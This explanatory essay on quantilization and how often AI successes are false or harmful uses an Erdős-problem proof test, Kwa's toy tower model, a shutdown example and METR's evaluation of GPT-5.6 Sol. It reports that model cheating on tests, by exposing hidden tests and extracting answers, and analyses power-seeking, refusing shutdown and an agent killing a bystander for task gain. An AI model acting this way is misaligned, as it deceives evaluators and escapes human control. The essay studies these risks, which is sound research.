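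Each AI model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model had no network access but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checked each submission and accepted only a complete proof of exactly the right statement.

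GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, solved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Epoch's less systematic attempts with Astra, often with more money, brought its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
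| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of the numbers has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

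Astra made another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them. By the rule of three, its average success rate on those attempts was below about 1.7%. Yet by October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Since somebody had solved problems by late October that Astra failed to solve in August, p can be low under one distribution without being low under another.

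The test reports failures as well as successes, which is unusual, and estimating p requires both. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI successes in mathematics but not failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator".

Even so, the results do not measure p for a human base distribution, because they are success rates for Astra, which its developer had trained far beyond imitating people. A single attempt was also not equivalent to a single draw, since Astra could try many ideas in 15 hours of work and discard the ones that failed.

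Human failure on the same problems puts only a weak upper limit on p. Suppose mathematicians had made 1,000 serious, independent attempts at Problem 1 since 1931. Their failure would show that p was probably below 0.3%, but it could still be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Nobody knows how many attempts they actually made, and Bloom chose the problems partly because those attempts had failed.

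The solutions may also be closer to existing human work than their history suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. After a first look, they thought the four proofs of Problem 126 used three distinct arguments, and the six disproofs of Problem 74 also used three. The base success rate p is the total probability of all the routes to a goal, so when there are several routes, p is higher than the probability of any one of them.

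The share of harmful actions was probably very small here, because the checker excludes almost all false proofs and the model had no network access. Such strict controls aren't possible for most ambitious goals.

### The murderous shortcut

In October 2024, Thomas Kwa described a toy model, *The murderous shortcut*, in which h starts close to zero and approaches 1 as a task gets longer. The model illustrates *instrumental convergence*, the tendency for very different goals to require the same means, such as gaining power or removing obstacles.

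In Kwa's example, an agent has to build a tower of N toy bricks in N steps while a person stands nearby. At each step, an agent sampling from the base distribution places a normal brick a quarter of the time, places a wobbly brick a quarter of the time, and does nothing almost half the time. With a tiny probability, m, the agent presses a button that kills the person and places a normal brick. Kwa sets m at 10⁻²⁰ to represent strong safety training. He then considers only the attempts that complete the tower, as a quantilizer with q = p would.

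In the first version, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones. Killing the person gains the agent nothing beyond the brick, and the chance that a completed tower involves no murder is

1/(1 + 2m)ᴺ.

This stays above one half until the tower has about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bricks, which Kwa rounds to 10²⁰.

In the second version, the person is clumsy and knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. A safe success now needs a normal brick at every step, which has a probability of one quarter each time. Once the person is dead, a wobbly brick works too, so each remaining step succeeds about half the time. Every additional brick therefore doubles the advantage of having killed the person early. Adding up over the step at which the first murder happens, the odds of murder among completed towers are

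4m · ((2 + 4m)ᴺ − 1)/(1 + 4m),

or approximately 4m · 2ᴺ.

| Bricks, N | Towers with a murder, first version | Towers with a murder, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 50 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.005% |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.4% |
| 65 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 60% |
| 75 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 99.9% |

At 75 bricks, the base distribution kills the person in fewer than one in 10¹⁸ attempts. But it completes the tower in only about one in 10⁴² attempts, and it kills the person in nearly all of those. For the person to survive a tower of 1,000 bricks, m would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which no training could plausibly achieve.

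Kwa reports similar results in several variations, including one where the agent can kill only on the first turn and one where it has to solve a maze. These results depend on the harmful act increasing the number of later actions that lead to success. He suggests that copying oneself onto a thousand servers would have the same effect in real life. An act that helps only once, as in the first version, stays rare.

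The result depends on how clumsy the base distribution is. Suppose it places a normal brick 95% of the time and a wobbly one 4% of the time, with m still at 10⁻²⁰. Killing the person then raises the chance of success at each later step only from 95% to 99%, and murder becomes the likelier explanation of success at about 1,040 bricks instead of 65. A competent base distribution is therefore better, because a person who is good at the ordinary steps has much less to gain from a shortcut, but the benefit still runs out if the task is long enough.

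Each step in the model is random and independent of the others, whereas people plan, and Kwa left out oversight and the way real training shapes an agent's goals. He called the model "mostly just interesting" to him and not directly concerning. It proves that h can be close to 1 even when ε is extremely small, but it doesn't provide an estimate of h for curing cancer.

### Handing the goal to a maximizer

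A similar shortcut is to hand the work to a powerful maximizer, which satisficing does not rule out. MIRI replies that such delegation can count as bizarre under a base distribution of human behavior, so a quantilizer will tend to avoid it.

The reply is sound for goals that people reach fairly often. Suppose people would build and release a maximizer in one attempt in a billion, and that it would then achieve the goal half the time. If people achieve the goal by ordinary means once in a million attempts, maximizers account for about 0.05% of successes. If they achieve it by ordinary means once in a trillion attempts, maximizers account for 99.8%. To keep that share to 1% for the harder goal, people would have to build and release a maximizer less than about once in 50 trillion attempts.

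So delegation has to be rare compared with ordinary success, not just rare overall. The designers also have to consider whose behavior they use, because records of modern technical work would make some forms of delegation look quite normal. For example, Epoch's agent for the Erdős test had a standard tool for handing work to subagents, though those subagents are not the unrestricted maximizers that MIRI had in mind.

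### Power-seeking and the base distribution

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli offer a more general argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They begin with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes, and death comes first in only two of them. Under the other four, an agent that takes its favorite outcome stays alive, which is the power-seeking choice.

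The argument requires only that the agent be *retargetable*, not that it be a maximizer. An agent is retargetable if, for each ranking that leads it to the smaller set of outcomes, swapping the outcomes' values can produce a ranking that leads it to the larger set. If there are n separate ways to do this for each such ranking, then at least n times as many rankings lead the agent to the larger set as to the smaller one. The result covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, as noted in the first section.

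A small example shows how much depends on that uniformity. Suppose an owner asks an assistant to shut down. The assistant can comply, or it can refuse and then reach either of two further outcomes. The table gives the number of rankings under which a quantilizer is more likely to refuse than to comply.

| Base distribution | q | Rankings that favor refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each outcome | 0.5 | 4 of 6 |
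| 90% comply, 5% for each way to refuse | 0.5 | 0 of 6 |
| 90% comply, 5% for each way to refuse | 0.05 | 4 of 6 |

With a human-like distribution in which people nearly always comply, the quantilizer at q = 0.5 complies at least 80% of the time, whatever its score rewards, so the tendency to seek power disappears. At q = 0.05, the agent keeps only its top-ranked outcome if that outcome is a refusal, so it behaves like a maximizer and the tendency returns. A human base distribution therefore protects against power-seeking only while q is large compared with the probability that people seek power in the same way, but unprecedented goals require a much smaller q.

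The theorem counts every ranking equally, but designers don't choose scores at random and might deliberately reward compliance. The theorem gives a reason to expect power-seeking under many incomplete scores, though it doesn't show how often a particular goal would lead to it.

### Successes that are really cheating

False successes are common enough to study in experiments, unlike catastrophes, which are too rare to count. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The result depended on how METR treated cheating.

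| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one case, the model revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

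The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours doesn't measure h. Time horizons come from a curve fitted to tasks of different lengths, so the ratio of two horizons doesn't give the share of successes that were false. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities, and the highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

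When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, which means that every recorded attempt at those tasks involved cheating. This is more informative than the estimates. It fits the idea that false successes make up a larger share of apparent successes as real success becomes harder, although a few tasks with exploitable faults could produce the same pattern.

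METR could count only the cheating it found. It saw the model's fairly open misbehavior as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies. It said a future model with much less visible misbehavior might be more worrying, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

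### From trained agents to quantilizers

GPT-5.6 Sol is not a quantilizer, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train a model to regularly use a cheat that people almost never attempt. If one person in 100,000 would extract the hidden answers, a 0.01-quantilizer that sampled from people's attempts would extract them at most one time in 1,000.

As with other false successes, this protection fails if honest success is rarer than cheating. If only one person in a million would complete the task honestly, and cheating scored the same as honest work, cheats would make up about 91% of the successes that a quantilizer draws on. METR's results show that capable systems can find faults in carefully built tests, but not how often people would use those faults, which is what matters for this quantilizer.

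A designer might instead use a trained agent, whose p is much higher, as the base distribution. But the cost bound is then a multiple of that agent's rate of cheating, which may already be too high for the bound to rule anything out.

The repeated-sampling experiments are closer to quantilization, since they sample from a fixed model and keep the outputs that pass a check. But most of them use models trained on far more than human demonstrations, and tasks where a wrong answer does no harm. They provide evidence about p when useful actions are moderately rare, but almost none about h.

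### The missing measurement

A direct test would measure p and h together, for the same task and the same base distribution. Researchers would draw many complete attempts at a task from a model of human behavior that had no further training. They would then check whether each success really achieved the goal and whether it caused harm. The score must not include the harm check. The attempts could run in a simulated laboratory or company, so harmful ones would do no real damage.

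*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends that researchers who train a model report more than the final score. They should also report how much probability the base model gave to correct answers on each problem, and which problems the model could solve before training but not after. Readers could use the reported probabilities to estimate p. Measuring h would require a similar record of how many of the base model's apparent successes were false or harmful.

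The main obstacle to measuring how often successes are harmful is the number of draws required. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of successes are harmful, researchers need about 300 successes, all harmless. If one draw in a thousand succeeds, that takes about 300,000 draws. At one in a million it takes about 300 million, and at one in a trillion, about 300 trillion.

Researchers could reduce the number of draws needed by sampling from a trained agent that succeeds often and correcting for the difference. If the agent takes action a with probability P(a), each success gets a weight of γ(a)/P(a) and each failure gets zero. The average weight over all draws is an estimate of p, and the same weights can be used to estimate h. But the method misses any success that the agent never produces, and experiments by Yue and colleagues suggest that training often removes solutions that the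 base model had. If harmful solutions were among those removed, the estimate of h would be too low.

Researchers could also estimate the probability of a rare event from a model's internal workings instead of waiting for examples. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton presents this as a useful problem for interpretability research, and thinks such methods may be more likely to work than those that only observe a model's outputs.

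Researchers could start with tasks of moderate difficulty and measure how h changes as p falls from one in ten to one in a thousand to one in a million. If h stayed flat, that would support stronger selection, at least for similar tasks. If it rose steadily, as in Kwa's second version, designers would be warned well before reaching an unprecedented goal. A flat h would be weaker evidence than a rising one, because at 50 bricks Kwa's tower still looks almost perfectly safe.
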